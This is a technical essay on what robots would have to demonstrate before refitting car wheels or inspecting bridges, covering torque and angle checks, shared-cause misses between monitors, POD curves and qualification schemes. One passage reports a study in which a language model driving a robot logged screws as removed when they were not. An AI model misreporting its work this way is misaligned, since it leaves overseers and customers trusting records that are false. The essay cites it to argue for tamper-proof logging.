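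### Checking the finished wheel

An independent check examines the wheel itself, so its result doesn't depend on how confident or hesitant the robot looked while fitting it. A mechanic with a separate torque wrench can find a skipped nut that no monitor detected, but a torque reading can still miss poor clamping on a rusty thread.

Suppose the robot makes an error on 1 wheel in 100, the monitor misses 1 error in 10, and the torque check misses 1 in 100. If the misses are independent, the rate of undetected errors is

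$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

This is ten bad wheels per million refits, exactly the illustrative tolerance in the harm estimate, so a mediocre robot combined with a monitor and a wrench appears to be good enough.

Now suppose that 5% of the errors escape both checks for a shared reason. For example, the work order says 80 newton-metres for a wheel that needs 120. The robot tightens the nuts to 80, and the monitor registers a normal run. The mechanic reads the same work order, sets the wrench to 80 and passes the wheel. If the other 95% of errors behave as before, the rate becomes

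$$\frac{1}{100}\left(0.05+0.95\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{100}\right)\approx\frac{5.1}{10{,}000}$$

| Per million refits | Independent misses | 5% with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the robot | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors that escape both checks for the shared reason | 0 | 500 |
| Other errors that escape both checks | 10 | 9.5 |
| Bad wheels that leave the garage | 10 | about 510 |

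The result is about fifty times too high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A better monitor or a more accurate wrench would change only the 9.5.

An ordinary test of the torque check would not reveal this, because the test would not include a wrong work order. A tester who loosens nuts by hand and sends the mechanic to find them supplies the correct torque, so the check misses 1 in 100, as claimed.

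### Testing whether checks are independent

The separate miss rates can't show that the torque check and the monitor fail independently. If the torque check misses 1 in 100 real errors and the monitor misses all of those too, the garage releases 1 bad wheel in 10,000, ten times the allowed rate, even though both miss rates are exactly as stated.

As with redundant versions of a program, the garage has to count how often both checks miss the same error, and that takes many errors. Even if the checks miss errors independently, the example uses up the whole tolerance, leaving no room for errors that escape both for a shared reason. If a better wrench missed only 1 error in 1,000, the garage could allow about 1 error in 1,100 to escape for a shared reason. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the garage would need about 3,300 errors, none of which escaped both checks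 for such a reason. At one error per 100 refits, collecting that many would take about 330,000 refits.

Planting errors is much faster, but the planted errors have to start where real ones do. Besides loosening nuts, the tester should put a wrong torque in the work order, supply a wrench that reads too high, and bring in a car with wheels that don't fit its hub. Neither the robot nor the mechanic should know which cars these are, and the tester has to correct every planted fault before a customer drives the car away. The method's weakness is that nobody knows whether the planted errors occur in the same proportions as real ones.

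A random audit of released cars can find causes of error that nobody thought to plant. The auditor needs a different wrench and a separate source for the torque values, or the audit will share the fault it is looking for. Suppose audits and the normal checks together find 1,000 real errors, of which the monitor missed 100 and the torque check missed 10. If the misses were independent, about one error would be missed by both. If eight were, the garage should look for what those eight have in common. Finding none would be reassuring, but it would rule out only a joint miss rate above about 3 in 1,000.

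Before any of these tests, someone can list what the robot, the monitor and the mechanic all depend on, such as the work order, the wrench calibration, the software supplier and the day's schedule. Some of these dependencies are easy to remove. For example, the mechanic's wrench could get its torque value from the car's registration number instead of the work order, although an error in the manufacturer's torque table would still affect both sources. The mechanic should also measure before seeing the monitor's verdict, because someone who has seen a pass may check more quickly.

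## What would a robot have to show before repairing vehicles?

German car companies tighten more than 100 million threaded fasteners every working day, according to *Inspection Process Management for Static Torques on Bolted Joints* (2024), a guide from VDA, the country's automotive industry association. Some of those joints can kill someone if they come loose, so manufacturers classify joints by the consequences of failure and control the dangerous ones more strictly. Most of these controls apply to the joint or the tool, and a garage could use them for a robot with little change, but they miss some errors that a good mechanic would notice.

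### Sorting repairs by consequence

The three categories come from VDI/VDE 2862, *Mindestanforderungen zum Einsatz von Schraubsystemen und -werkzeugen* (2012), a guideline by two German engineering associations. It applies to companies that repair cars as well as those that build them. The table's definitions follow VDA, while the examples and the last column are a proposal for robots.

| Category | If the joint fails | Example repairs | What a robot would have to show |
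|---|---|---|---|
| A | The vehicle very probably becomes unsafe and endangers life | Wheels, brakes, steering, seat belts | Errors rarer than a set limit, and an independent check of every job |
| B | The vehicle cannot reach the nearest workshop by itself | Drive belt, fuel pump | Few breakdowns over several thousand supervised jobs |
| C | Neither of these | Interior trim, number plate | An ordinary success rate and no damage to nearby parts |

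A robot that succeeds in 90% of attempts might be good enough for category C, because the owner can see a crooked panel and complain.

VDI/VDE tell users to classify each joint separately and to ignore damage that a failed part does to other parts. That is reasonable for choosing a wrench but too narrow for a robot, because an arm refitting a plastic wheel-arch liner, a category C job, can pinch the brake hose behind it. A garage should therefore classify a robot's job by everything the arm can reach.

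The categories also cover only threaded joints. An airbag connector left unplugged or air trapped in a brake line is as dangerous as a loose category A bolt, and a high-voltage battery can electrocute someone during the repair. For these jobs, the garage needs other measurements, such as an electrical test of the airbag circuit.

### A manufacturer's wheel procedure

Tesla's *Wheel Assembly (Remove and Install)* (2026) sets out the refitting of a wheel with six nuts. Leaving out the lifting tool, the mechanic does the following:

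1. Put the wheel in position and start all six nuts by hand, the bottom one first.
2. Tighten them lightly in a criss-cross pattern.
3. Lower the car until the tyres touch the ground.
4. Tighten the nuts to 205 newton-metres, again criss-cross.
5. Fit the cap and take the car off the lift.

An assessor can check almost all of this by measurement: the six separate nuts, the order of tightening, the final torque on each nut, and the position of the lift. A robot that applied the 120 newton-metres from the earlier wheel example would tighten every nut to only 59% of its target torque.

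The third step requires the tyres to be on the ground before the final tightening, so an interlock can't keep the lift up until every nut has reached full torque. It should instead let the car down until the tyres touch the ground, then block the last step so that nobody can drive away before every nut is at full torque.

Tesla marks the procedure as a draft and warns that cautions may be missing. The procedure gives no tolerance for the 205 newton-metre torque and no steps for cleaning the hub or checking the nuts' torque again after some driving. An experienced mechanic would probably wipe a rusty hub without being told, but for a robot, someone has to write that step down and define what counts as clean.

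### Torque, angle and clamping force

Torque is only an indirect measure of the force that clamps the wheel to the hub. VDA relate the two by

$$M = F\left(0.16\,P + 0.58\,d_2\,\mu_G + \frac{D_{Km}}{2}\,\mu_K\right)$$

Here M is the torque, F the clamping force, P the distance the nut advances per turn, and d₂ the mean diameter of the thread. D_Km is the mean diameter of the surface the nut turns against, and μ_G and μ_K are the friction coefficients in the thread and under the nut. Only the first term produces clamping force. The other two are friction, which leaves just 8–16% of the torque to clamp the parts.

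A stud with P = 1.5 mm, d₂ = 11 mm and D_Km = 16 mm, tightened to 120 newton-metres, has a clamping force of about 61 kilonewtons if both friction coefficients are 0.12. If rust doubles both coefficients, the force falls to about 33 kilonewtons, although the wrench shows the same torque. Even in normal production, the highest clamping force from torque-controlled tightening is usually about twice the lowest, according to VDA.

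A wrench that also measures the angle the nut turns can detect much of this error. A quarter turn moves this nut 0.375 mm along the stud regardless of friction, which stretches the stud and compresses the wheel. On the rusty stud, the torque rises from a light starting value to 120 newton-metres in roughly half the usual angle, so the wrench can flag the nut.

Junkers (2016) lists the requirements for the most critical joints in the guideline's second part, which covers machinery and plant. The tightening system must directly measure one quantity for control and a different one for monitoring, with a duplicate sensor for one of the two. It must also test itself, detect faulty signals and make the results available. The first part, which covers cars, leaves documentation to the user, so a garage has to decide for itself whether to store a record for each nut.

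VDI/VDE describe their minimum requirements as independent of design, so these measurements work whether a person or a robot holds the wrench. But the guideline sets separate requirements for automatic stations, hand-held power tools and manual tools, and a robot arm holding a mechanic's cordless wrench doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The requirements for automatic stations are the sensible choice, because no person is holding the tool to feel a nut bind. A draft revision, VDI/VDE's *Minimum restrictions for application of fastening systems and tools* (2025), would have users choose tools after a risk assessment, but the German catalogue still listed the 2012 VDI/VDE edition as current in July 2026.

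Torque and angle together still leave some errors undetected:

| Error | Torque | Angle | What finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped nut | No reading | No reading | A record of each nut's position |
| Rusty or dry thread | Normal | Too small | The angle limit |
| Damaged or crossed thread | Often normal at the end | Usually abnormal | A low torque limit on the first turns |
| Dirt or paint between wheel and hub | Normal | May be normal | Inspection before fitting, another measurement after driving |
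| Nut with the wrong seat | Normal | May be normal | A check of the part |
| Wheel made for another hub | Normal | May be normal | A check of the part |
| Wrong torque in the work order | Matches the wrong target | Matches the wrong target | A second source for the torque |

Manufacturers miss faulty joints too. Computer&Automation's *Torque measurement* repeats a consultancy's estimate that faulty bolted joints contribute to 20% of recalls. The figure is third-hand and includes faulty designs as well as faulty tightening.

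### Checking a nut without hiding the error

To check a nut with an ordinary click wrench, a mechanic sets the wrench to the specified torque and pulls. If the wrench clicks before the nut moves, the nut passes. VDA reserves this method for exceptional cases in series production, partly because it cannot detect an overtightened nut.

This check has a worse flaw for testing robots, because the mechanic tightens a loose nut while checking it. The car leaves in good order, but nobody counts the robot's error unless the mechanic notices and records the movement. VDA recommends marking the nut's starting position or using an electronic wrench that records the angle. Its preferred method is to turn the fastener slightly further and record the torque needed. That turn permanently changes the joint, so a second inspector cannot repeat the measurement under the same conditions. The measurement also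 has to be made at a fixed time after tightening, before the joint carries load or heats up.

VDA wants evidence that a measurement is precise enough before a company relies on it. In its example, two people each measure four samples three times, and the resulting uncertainty may be at most 30% of the tolerance. If a wheel nut passes at a torque between 108 and 132 newton-metres, the measurement would have to be accurate to within about 3.6 newton-metres.

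### How far robots have come

Allen, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID*, built a robot that unscrews the top cover of an 800-volt battery pack from a Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric car. An arm on a gantry presses a powered nut-runner onto each screw and follows the screw upwards as it comes out. After discharging the battery, the researchers compared three ways of locating the screws. The percentages they report are consistent with 204 attempts per method.

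| How the robot locates the screws | Removed at first attempt | Time for the cover |
|---|---|---|
| A person guides the arm to each screw beforehand | 97% | 24 minutes |
| A camera scans the battery once | 57% | 29 minutes |
| The camera also corrects the position at each screw | 83% | 36 minutes |
| Human worker, for comparison | 100% | 17 minutes |

The system has two learned parts: a detector that finds screws in camera images, and a language model that turns an instruction into calls to the robot's functions. Conventional software plans and controls the movement. The most reliable method did not use the detector. A longer socket extension mattered more than any camera, raising the success rate from 47% to 97% because its play let the robot search for the screw head with the socket.

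Allen and colleagues consider 97% sufficient for industrial use if the taught positions are still correct when another battery is put in place. That is plausible for disassembly, because someone will notice if a remaining screw holds the cover down, but there is no such sign when the robot fails to tighten a nut.

In a second experiment, more relevant to repair, the researchers told the language model to remove the five screws still in the cover and update the inventory. When it had to find the right function among about 40, it failed in 13 of 30 runs. In 11 of those, it recorded all five screws as removed although at most one had come out. When the researchers gave it a purpose-built function that updated the inventory only after confirmed removal, all 30 runs succeeded. Thirty successes rule out only failure rates above about 10%, but the result still supports having a garage robot's wrench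 record the work automatically, in a record the model cannot edit.

*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) studies actual bolt tightening, on a clamp that joins two pipes, and describes no learned component. A driver turns the bolt until it measures the target torque, and a person approves each step before the next begins. The researchers supplied the bolt's position instead of having a camera find it.

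Pagliara and colleagues first misaligned the socket on purpose. With a rigid controller, the arm hit the bolt with a peak force of 163 newtons, and the safety stop tripped in all 20 trials. With a controller that yields on contact, the peak was 50 newtons and the stop never tripped. They then simulated a broken driver and had an experienced operator tighten the bolt by steering the arm remotely. This worked in 19 of 20 trials, and in the remaining trial the arm hit itself. They acknowledge that an operator can approve a step even when the joint is defective, because torque and a camera picture do not reveal every defect. They tested one bolt at a time, so the results do not cover the order in which a wheel's nuts are tightened.

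RoboTire's tyre-changing system is the closest example to a robot repairing vehicles in a garage. *RoboTire installs its first system at Discount Tire* (Wessling, 2022) reported that the system had begun work at a shop in Fountain Hills, Arizona. It removed, lifted and refitted the wheels, and could change four tyres in under 25 minutes while technicians supervised it and did the balancing. The company credited machine learning and high-definition cameras, but did not say which steps were learned or how often nuts were badly tightened. It is unclear whether the system is still in use.

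In a comment below the article, a reader who had worked at Discount Tire for almost three years said that wheel nuts swell until the socket no longer fits, studs corrode, and rust on the hub can keep a wheel from seating. He suggested using the robot only on nearly new cars. The problems he described are a good starting list of the conditions a wheel robot has to handle or refuse to work on.

### Mechanics, aircraft inspectors and robots

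Rules on who may repair a car vary widely. In Germany, a master craftsman normally has to run the workshop. Michigan tests and certifies mechanics, but most American states do not. In Britain, anyone may repair a customer's brakes for money without a licence. Periodic vehicle inspections find some bad repairs, often months later. In many places, customers rely mostly on the mechanic's training and the garage's fear of liability.

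Airlines work under much stricter rules. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration approves repair stations, including their premises, equipment, staff and procedures. An airline must list the jobs that could endanger the aircraft if someone did them badly or used the wrong part. An authorised inspector who did not do the work must examine each of these jobs. European rules likewise require maintenance organisations to check for errors after critical tasks, commonly through an independent inspection.

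The aircraft system suits a robot better, at least for category A work. The light system for cars works as well as it does because mechanics can feel a nut bind and know they will be blamed if the wheel comes off. A learned policy has no such stake, and it can't detect a binding nut without the right sensors. Approving an organisation also lets an authority examine the whole arrangement, including the bay, the wrench, the version of the model and the source of the torque values.

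The rule on inspectors should also bar a second robot running the same model from counting as a different inspector. The inspector should be a person or a device that uses neither the repairing robot's model nor its torque data.

Garage owners could object that this holds robots to a standard few mechanics meet. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study in which 67.6% of participants made a mistake while tightening five bolts with a calibrated torque wrench, such as using the wrong order or failing to change the torque setting. A robot with a programmed sequence should rarely make those mistakes, and rules that excluded it could leave the work to people who make them more often. The objection has merit, but it supports giving mechanics a recording wrench more than it supports letting robots work unchecked. Checking five nuts takes a couple of minutes and is worth doing on jobs where a mistake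 could kill someone.

### An acceptance plan for refitting a wheel

The plan below uses the example wheel, with five nuts tightened to 120 newton-metres, and the limit of one bad wheel in 10,000 refits. All the numbers in the plan are illustrative, and a real garage would set its own with the manufacturer and whoever approves the work.

The garage first defines the robot's operating domain. The robot works in one bay, on twelve car models, with wheels and nuts from the manufacturer's parts list. It does not work on locking nuts or visibly damaged studs. Cars outside these limits go to a mechanic. A mechanic also cleans and photographs the hub before the robot starts, because no torque reading reveals dirt behind the wheel.

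Next, the robot needs hard limits that its policy cannot change. The wrench looks up the target torque by the car's registration number and checks it against the work order. It applies at most 5 newton-metres for the first three turns of each nut, so that a crossed thread stalls it. It stops if the nut's angle at full torque is outside the range measured on good wheels. The lift lets the tyres touch the ground but does not release the car until five different nut positions have good readings and the independent check is complete.

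The trials have two stages. In the first, testers plant eight kinds of fault: the seven errors in the table above and a wrench that reads too high. To provoke a skipped nut, they interrupt the robot after the third one. They plant each fault 299 times. The robot passes if it stops and calls a mechanic, and fails if it releases the wheel as finished. If it passes every time, testers can be 95% confident, for each kind of fault, that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. At ten minutes each, the 2,392 trials take one robot about 17 days. Testers also use ultrasound to measure how much the studs stretch, since stretch shows the clamping force more directly than torque does.

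The second stage is supervised work on customers' cars, with the model frozen throughout. Twenty robots that each refit 30 wheels a day need 50 days to reach the 29,956 error-free refits that support the limit. A mechanic marks and measures every nut before the car leaves. Any nut that turns too easily counts as an error, even though the mechanic then tightens it.

The wrench stores each nut's position, the target torque and its source, the torque and angle curve, the time, and any interruption. The record also includes the model version, the wrench's last calibration, the photograph of the hub, and the result of the independent check.

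That check continues after acceptance, because the limit of 1 in 10,000 depends on it. The mechanic uses a different wrench and looks up the torque separately. The garage also invites a random sample of customers back after about 100 kilometres and measures the nuts again, which can reveal joints that have settled.

Finally, the plan needs conditions for stopping the fleet. A fleet that refits a million wheels a year at the permitted error rate makes about two errors a week, so halting every robot after each error would be impractical. The operator could instead halt the fleet when the checks catch six errors in one week, which would happen by chance only about once every two years at the permitted rate. If an update caused the robots to refit one wheel in a hundred incorrectly, the checks would catch the sixth error after about a quarter of a day's work, and on average fewer than one bad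 wheel would have left undetected by then.

That count leaves out any fault that also gets past the check, so the operator should halt the fleet as soon as one bad wheel is found after release. At the permitted rate, only about ten such wheels a year should leave the garages. Before the robots resume work, the operator uses the records to find and recall every car serviced with the same model version, wrench or torque source as the bad wheel.

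## What would a robot have to show before inspecting infrastructure?

Checking a robot's inspection takes as long as the inspection itself, because someone has to look at the whole structure again to find any crack the robot missed. Engineers therefore test inspection methods in advance, on parts with known flaws. Most of these tests would work for a robot, although some of the rules around them were written for human inspectors.

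### Four steps that can fail unnoticed

A drone might inspect a bridge girder for fatigue cracks, which grow in steel under repeated loading. It would have to reach the girder, cover the whole surface, record usable pictures and judge what they show.

| Step | A failure that nobody notices | A way to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the place | The drone loses its satellite signal under the deck and photographs the neighbouring girder | Numbered markers on the girder that appear in the pictures |
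| Covering the surface | A brace hides the end of a weld | A map of the photographed surface that shows the gaps |
| Recording usable data | Wind shakes the camera and blurs the picture | A sharpness check on every picture |
| Judging the data | The model takes a crack for a scratch in the paint | Trials on known cracks |

The recording can easily miss a crack. If a picture 4,000 pixels wide covers 2 metres of steel, each pixel covers 0.5 millimetres, so a crack 0.1 millimetres wide fills a fifth of a pixel and may leave no visible trace. To get one pixel per 0.1 millimetres, the drone has to fly at a fifth of the distance and take 25 times as many pictures. If it then drifts at 0.5 metres per second during a 1/500-second exposure, the picture blurs by 1 millimetre, or ten pixels, and a model may well report no defects.

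The overall chance of finding a crack is the product of the four steps, where each figure is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have. With illustrative values,

$$0.98\times0.95\times0.90\times0.90\approx0.75$$

A developer who tested only the model, on good pictures, would report the last figure, 90%.

"No defect found" is the result that most needs assurance. If a robot reports a crack, an engineer takes a closer look and soon discovers any false alarm. If it misses a crack, the bridge stays open and nobody may notice until the next inspection, which may be two years away. Because defects are usually rare, even a bad inspection can have high overall accuracy. If 1 weld in 100 is cracked, a robot that reports every weld as sound without inspecting any is right 99% of the time. Tests should therefore measure the share of cracked welds that the robot finds. The robot also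 needs a separate result, "not inspected", for every surface it could not see clearly.

### What human inspectors miss

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) was the first comprehensive study of how well people inspect bridges visually. In it, 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies performed ten tasks on seven bridges.

Six of the tasks were routine inspections, in which inspectors rate the deck, the structure that carries it and the supports below on a scale from 0 to 9. On average, each part received four or five different ratings. The researchers predicted from this spread that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two.

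The inspectors did worse on in-depth inspections, which are supposed to find cracks. In one task, they made more than 300 inspections of details with small weld cracks and correctly identified cracks in 12. Seven of the 44 inspectors accounted for all 12. In another task, 3 of 42 inspectors noticed a crack the researchers had planted. Inspectors also struggled with concrete. Only five of 22 teams estimated the share of a deck that had delaminated (separated into layers) to within 5 percentage points of the reference figure of 19%.

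Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, updated the crack results. They hung steel specimens with known cracks from a frame about 25 feet (8 metres) above the ground and sent 30 bridge inspectors up in a lift. On painted steel, the inspectors found 65% of the 70 cracks on average, with individual scores ranging from 31% to 86%.

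Eleven of them also inspected weathering steel, which is left unpainted and forms a protective layer of rust, and found 11% of the cracks. That figure may be too low for a real bridge, because rust had grown over cracks that traffic would have kept fresh. The same eleven found 4% from the ground.

The 65% is probably too high for real bridges, though. These inspectors knew they were being tested, and cracks were far more common on the frame than on a real bridge, where their rarity makes them easier to miss. Inspectors with more years in the job found slightly fewer cracks.

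All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks, one 3¼ inches (8 cm) long. This would almost never happen if their misses were independent. Rotating inspectors, as Arkansas must now do after the Hernando de Soto Bridge fracture, would not have caught those three.

The average inspector's performance in these results is a low standard for robots, since a robot could exceed it by finding only 75% of the cracks.

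### The probability of detection curve

An average detection rate depends on which cracks happen to be in the test. Engineers therefore plot the probability of detection (POD), the chance that an inspection finds a flaw, against the flaw's size *a*. When each result is either a hit or a miss, they usually fit a logistic curve:

$$\text{POD}(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 a)}}$$

Here β₁ determines how quickly detection improves with size, and β₀ shifts the curve sideways. Many analysts use the logarithm of *a* instead of *a* itself.

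Campbell and colleagues found a POD of 50% for cracks 1 inch long and 90% for cracks 5.5 inches long. At 50%, the exponent must be zero, so β₀ + β₁ = 0. At 90%, the odds of detection are 9 to 1, so β₀ + 5.5β₁ = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Solving the two equations gives β₁ ≈ 0.49 per inch and β₀ ≈ −0.49.

| Crack length | POD from this curve |
|---|---|
| ½ inch (1.3 cm) | 44% |
| 1 inch (2.5 cm) | 50% |
| 3 inches (7.6 cm) | 73% |
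| 5½ inches (14 cm) | 90% |

The formula gives 38% for a crack of zero length, so nobody should use this curve for cracks shorter than half an inch, the smallest size tested.

Testing on a limited number of flaws gives only an estimate of the POD curve. Engineers usually want a₉₀/₉₅, the flaw size at which they can be 95% confident that the POD is at least 90%. An inspection may well miss a crack smaller than this, so they must schedule the next inspection before such a crack could grow to a dangerous size.

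Campbell and colleagues could not calculate a₉₀/₉₅ because the inspectors differed too much from one another. Three of them were no better at finding long cracks than short ones. Robots running copies of one frozen model with the same cameras should perform alike, which is an advantage here, but they would also miss the same cracks.

### The 29-flaw test

The simplest way to demonstrate a POD of 90% is to apply the error-free count used for wheel refits to 29 flaws of one size. If an inspector's true POD is exactly 90%, the chance of finding all of them is

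$$0.9^{29}\approx0.047$$

An inspector with a 90% probability of detection (POD) for flaws of a given size has less than a 5% chance of finding 29 out of 29 such flaws. Finding all 29 therefore shows with 95% confidence that the POD is at least 90% for flaws of that size. With 28 flaws, the chance would be 5.2%, which is slightly too high.

Like the refit test, the 29-flaw test often fails good candidates. An inspector who finds 98% of such flaws will miss at least one of the 29 about 44% of the time. The test must also use 29 different flaws. A test of detection alone is never enough, because a robot that marked every weld as cracked would pass it.

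### False alarms

A fair trial therefore includes more sound parts than flawed ones. In the trial on painted steel, each inspector reported between 14 and 268 cracks that did not exist. They averaged 90 of these false reports, alongside 46 real cracks. Inspectors who raised more false alarms did not find more real cracks.

Each false alarm costs money because someone has to return with a lift and test the spot more thoroughly. If a visit costs $300 (an illustrative figure), the average inspector in the trial would have caused $27,000 of needless work and the worst about $80,000.

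When drones take many pictures and few show a crack, most alarms can be false, as with the monitor on the wheel robot. If 10 of 10,000 pictures show a crack, and the model flags 9 of those and 2% of the others, the engineer has to find the 9 real cracks among about 209 alarms and may reject some of the real ones. Tests should therefore measure the detection rate of the model and the engineer working together.

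ASTM's (2021) guide to software that helps people read digital X-ray images treats a false alarm as less serious than a missed flaw. That is the right priority for a bridge, but the owner still needs to know the rates of both. A developer can almost always raise the probability of detection (POD) by lowering the alarm threshold, so a POD curve without a false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how good the model is.

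A change in a model's false-alarm rate can also warn of a problem. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) points out that an inspection offers many more opportunities for false alarms than for missed flaws. When a model receives data unlike its training data, its false-alarm rate will therefore usually rise before anyone notices missed flaws. An owner should also investigate a sudden fall in the rate, because a fogged lens can hide both the cracks and the scratches that a model mistakes for them.

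### Qualifying people and methods

ISO 9712:2021 covers the certification of people who do non-destructive testing, the examination of parts without damaging them. Candidates need training, practical experience, good enough eyesight and a pass in written and practical exams. The standard doesn't cover the certification of robots, but a robot could still take the practical exam, in which candidates look for flaws in test pieces. A pass would mean less than it does for a person, because examiners know from long experience how well people who pass cope with other flaws, and nobody has that experience with a new model.

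The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which works mainly for the nuclear industry, assesses the whole inspection, including the procedure, the equipment and the people. The fifth edition of its method, ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), came out in April. In outline, a full qualification works like this:

1. The parties agree on the component, the types and sizes of flaw to be found, and what the inspection must achieve.
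2. A technical justification collects the evidence that the method can find those flaws, such as physical reasoning, computer models, laboratory studies and field experience.
3. The justification also identifies the essential parameters, the few variables that strongly affect the result, and the range in which each may vary. For a drone, these might include the distance to the steel and the light.
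4. An independent qualification body assesses this evidence and supervises trials on test pieces. In an open trial, the inspectors know about the flaws beforehand. In a blind trial, they do not.
5. The resulting qualification is valid only within the agreed boundaries.

ENIQ doesn't rely only on counting how many flaws an inspection finds, because making enough flawed test pieces for every case is often impractical. Gandossi and Simola (2007) note in *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* that the process generally ends in a statement about whether there is high confidence in the inspection. That is enough to approve a method, but an engineer setting the next inspection date needs a number. Lindgren likewise argues in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* that engineering decisions require statistical bounds on performance.

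The method suits robots fairly well, and ENIQ considers its principles equally applicable outside nuclear plants. Physical reasoning is the weak point for a learned model. A physicist can explain why a larger crack reflects more ultrasound, but not why a network ignored the echo. ENIQ's guidance on machine learning therefore expects the justification to rest more on experiments. It recommends the following:

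- The developer freezes the model before qualification.
- The data for the final test are independent of the training data.
- One blind trial replaces the separate open and blind trials. The pass mark may be every flaw at or above the target size.
- The trial includes flaws smaller than the target, to show how much margin the model has, and may include types that were rare in its training data.

SNETP, the association that publishes ENIQ's documents, still listed the guidance in its first edition in a November 2025 copy of *ENIQ reports*. *Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* reports that the qualification bodies its researchers met consider the ENIQ framework flexible enough for such models.

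The French classification society Bureau Veritas calls for continuous monitoring and dynamic adjustments in its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025). Freezing the model can be reconciled with this if a second copy learns from new inspections while the frozen one does the work. In this arrangement, which ENIQ describes, nobody may use the second copy's results until that copy has been qualified as the next version.

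A larger gap is that the guidance is written for models that analyse data. A generalist robot also decides where to point the camera or press the probe, so its movements determine what data it gets. A blind trial on stored pictures would test only the last of the four steps. In the trial, the robot itself has to inspect a full-size structure with hidden flaws.

American nuclear plants use a similar approach. Section XI of the ASME code sets the engineering rules for inspecting plants in service, and its Appendix VIII requires ultrasonic inspection systems and their operators to demonstrate their performance on test pieces that contain flaws. These requirements vary with the component (ENIQ, 2025).

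### The US bridge rules

American bridge rules emphasize access and qualifications more than measured performance. They are strictest for nonredundant steel tension members, which are steel parts under tension whose failure could bring down part or all of a bridge. The tie girder at Memphis is one example. These members require a hands-on inspection, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Bridge Inspection Standards* define as one within arm's length of the member. The inspector examines the member visually and may also use other techniques, such as ultrasound.

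A drone hovering half a metre from a girder is literally within arm's length, but without an arm it can't scrape off rust or feel an edge. The rules also define a nationally certified bridge inspector as an "individual" who meets the requirements for a team leader. The natural reading is that a drone can help with a hands-on inspection but can't replace the inspector.

| Scheme | What a learned robot could satisfy | What presumes a person |
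|---|---|---|
| ISO 9712 | The practical exam | Training, experience, eyesight and the certificate itself |
| ENIQ | Technical justification and blind trials, with a frozen model | Personnel qualification, where a person still analyses the data |
| ASME Section XI, Appendix VIII | The search for hidden flaws in test pieces | The qualification of the operator |
| US bridge rules | Taking close-up pictures and ultrasonic readings | The certified team leader, and probably the arm's-length inspection |

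The last row has the odd consequence that a person who has completed the required training may inspect the most critical girders without ever showing how many cracks they can find, while a robot with a measured POD of 90% may not inspect them alone. Campbell and colleagues recommend that inspectors also have to pass a practical test. If states introduced one, they could give it to robots too and compare their results with those of human inspectors.

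### Who signs the result?

Regulators and classification societies, which set and check technical rules for ships and offshore structures, mostly accept robots as tools for gathering data. ENR reports that the 2022 revision of the US bridge rules added no new requirements for drones, but that the team leader must stay on site throughout a drone-assisted inspection. The leader is responsible for the inspection and the report. Ship surveyors use drones and crawling robots to see high or cramped parts of a hull without scaffolding, and the surveyor decides whether the pictures are good enough.

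Automated ultrasonic systems scan the girth welds that join lengths of pipeline. DNV (2019) recommends approving these systems in two stages, first by qualifying the system and then by validating the procedure for each project. This would be a sensible model for robots too, because a drone that works well on one type of bridge may not fit between the girders of another.

Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE*, which is advisory, leaves responsibility for the outcome with qualified people and organisations, however much the software helps. But a signature means less if the person who signs has not seen most of the data. ENIQ's guidance distinguishes four roles for a model, and the table adds a robot that only gathers data:

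| Role | Who judges the areas reported as clean | What the system has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The robot gathers data and a person analyses all of it | The person | Access, coverage and data quality |
| A model gives a second opinion after the person's analysis | The person | The above, and detection, because its opinion may influence the person |
| A model marks suspicious areas while the person looks at everything | The person | The same |
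| A model selects the areas that the person looks at | The model | Detection and location of flaws, with strong evidence about misses |
| A model analyses everything alone | The model | Detection, location, type and size of flaws |

The important change comes when the model selects which pictures the engineer sees. The engineer then no longer checks any area the model passed as clean, though the process still looks like human supervision because an engineer confirms every reported crack. This arrangement saves the most time short of full autonomy. The random audits and planted errors proposed for wheels would also work here. A second engineer would examine a sample of the unselected pictures, and known cracks would be mixed in among the rest.

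There is no established test even for robots that only gather data. Connor and Capa Salinas (2025), in *Development of an Integrated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Validation Center*, found no standard way to verify that a drone can inspect a bridge, so owners rely on vendors' claims. The researchers developed several tests. In one, a drone flies through a chamber of mock bridge parts fitted with resolution charts. Others expose it to wind or different temperatures, and a practical test resembles an on-site inspection.

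These tests would check access, coverage and image quality, which is what a data-gathering robot has to show. They would not check whether a model can recognise a crack in a sharp image.

### The robot as a hazard

Robots can make inspection safer. A drone, for example, spares an inspector from working in a lift above traffic or water. But it also introduces new dangers, which an assessor has to weigh against those of the human inspection it replaces.

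In a refinery or a fuel tank, a spark from a motor or an overheating battery can ignite gas. Equipment used there needs explosion protection, which in Europe must meet the ATEX rules. The site operator divides the area into zones by how often an explosive mixture is likely to be present, and each robot may enter only the zones its hardware is suitable for. A new battery or camera can invalidate a robot's approval for a zone even if its policy has not changed.

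Current can jump through the air from high-voltage equipment to a robot's metal arm. The safe distance depends on the voltage, which a camera can't measure. The operator therefore has to switch the equipment off or give the robot a map of forbidden areas, which a safety filter can enforce.

Drones can fall, and cutting the power ensures that they do. Small models weigh about 5 pounds (2.3 kg). Ignoring air resistance, one that falls 30 metres hits the ground at about 87 kilometres an hour, with an energy of about 680 joules. A hard hat offers little protection against that, so the operator has to keep people out of the area below. A crawler that clings to a girder with magnets can also fall, so it needs a safety line, as does any tool or sensor it carries.

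Each of these precautions can leave a gap in the inspection. If a forbidden area around a live cable keeps the robot from seeing part of the girder behind it, the report has to list that part as not inspected.

### One model, many detection curves

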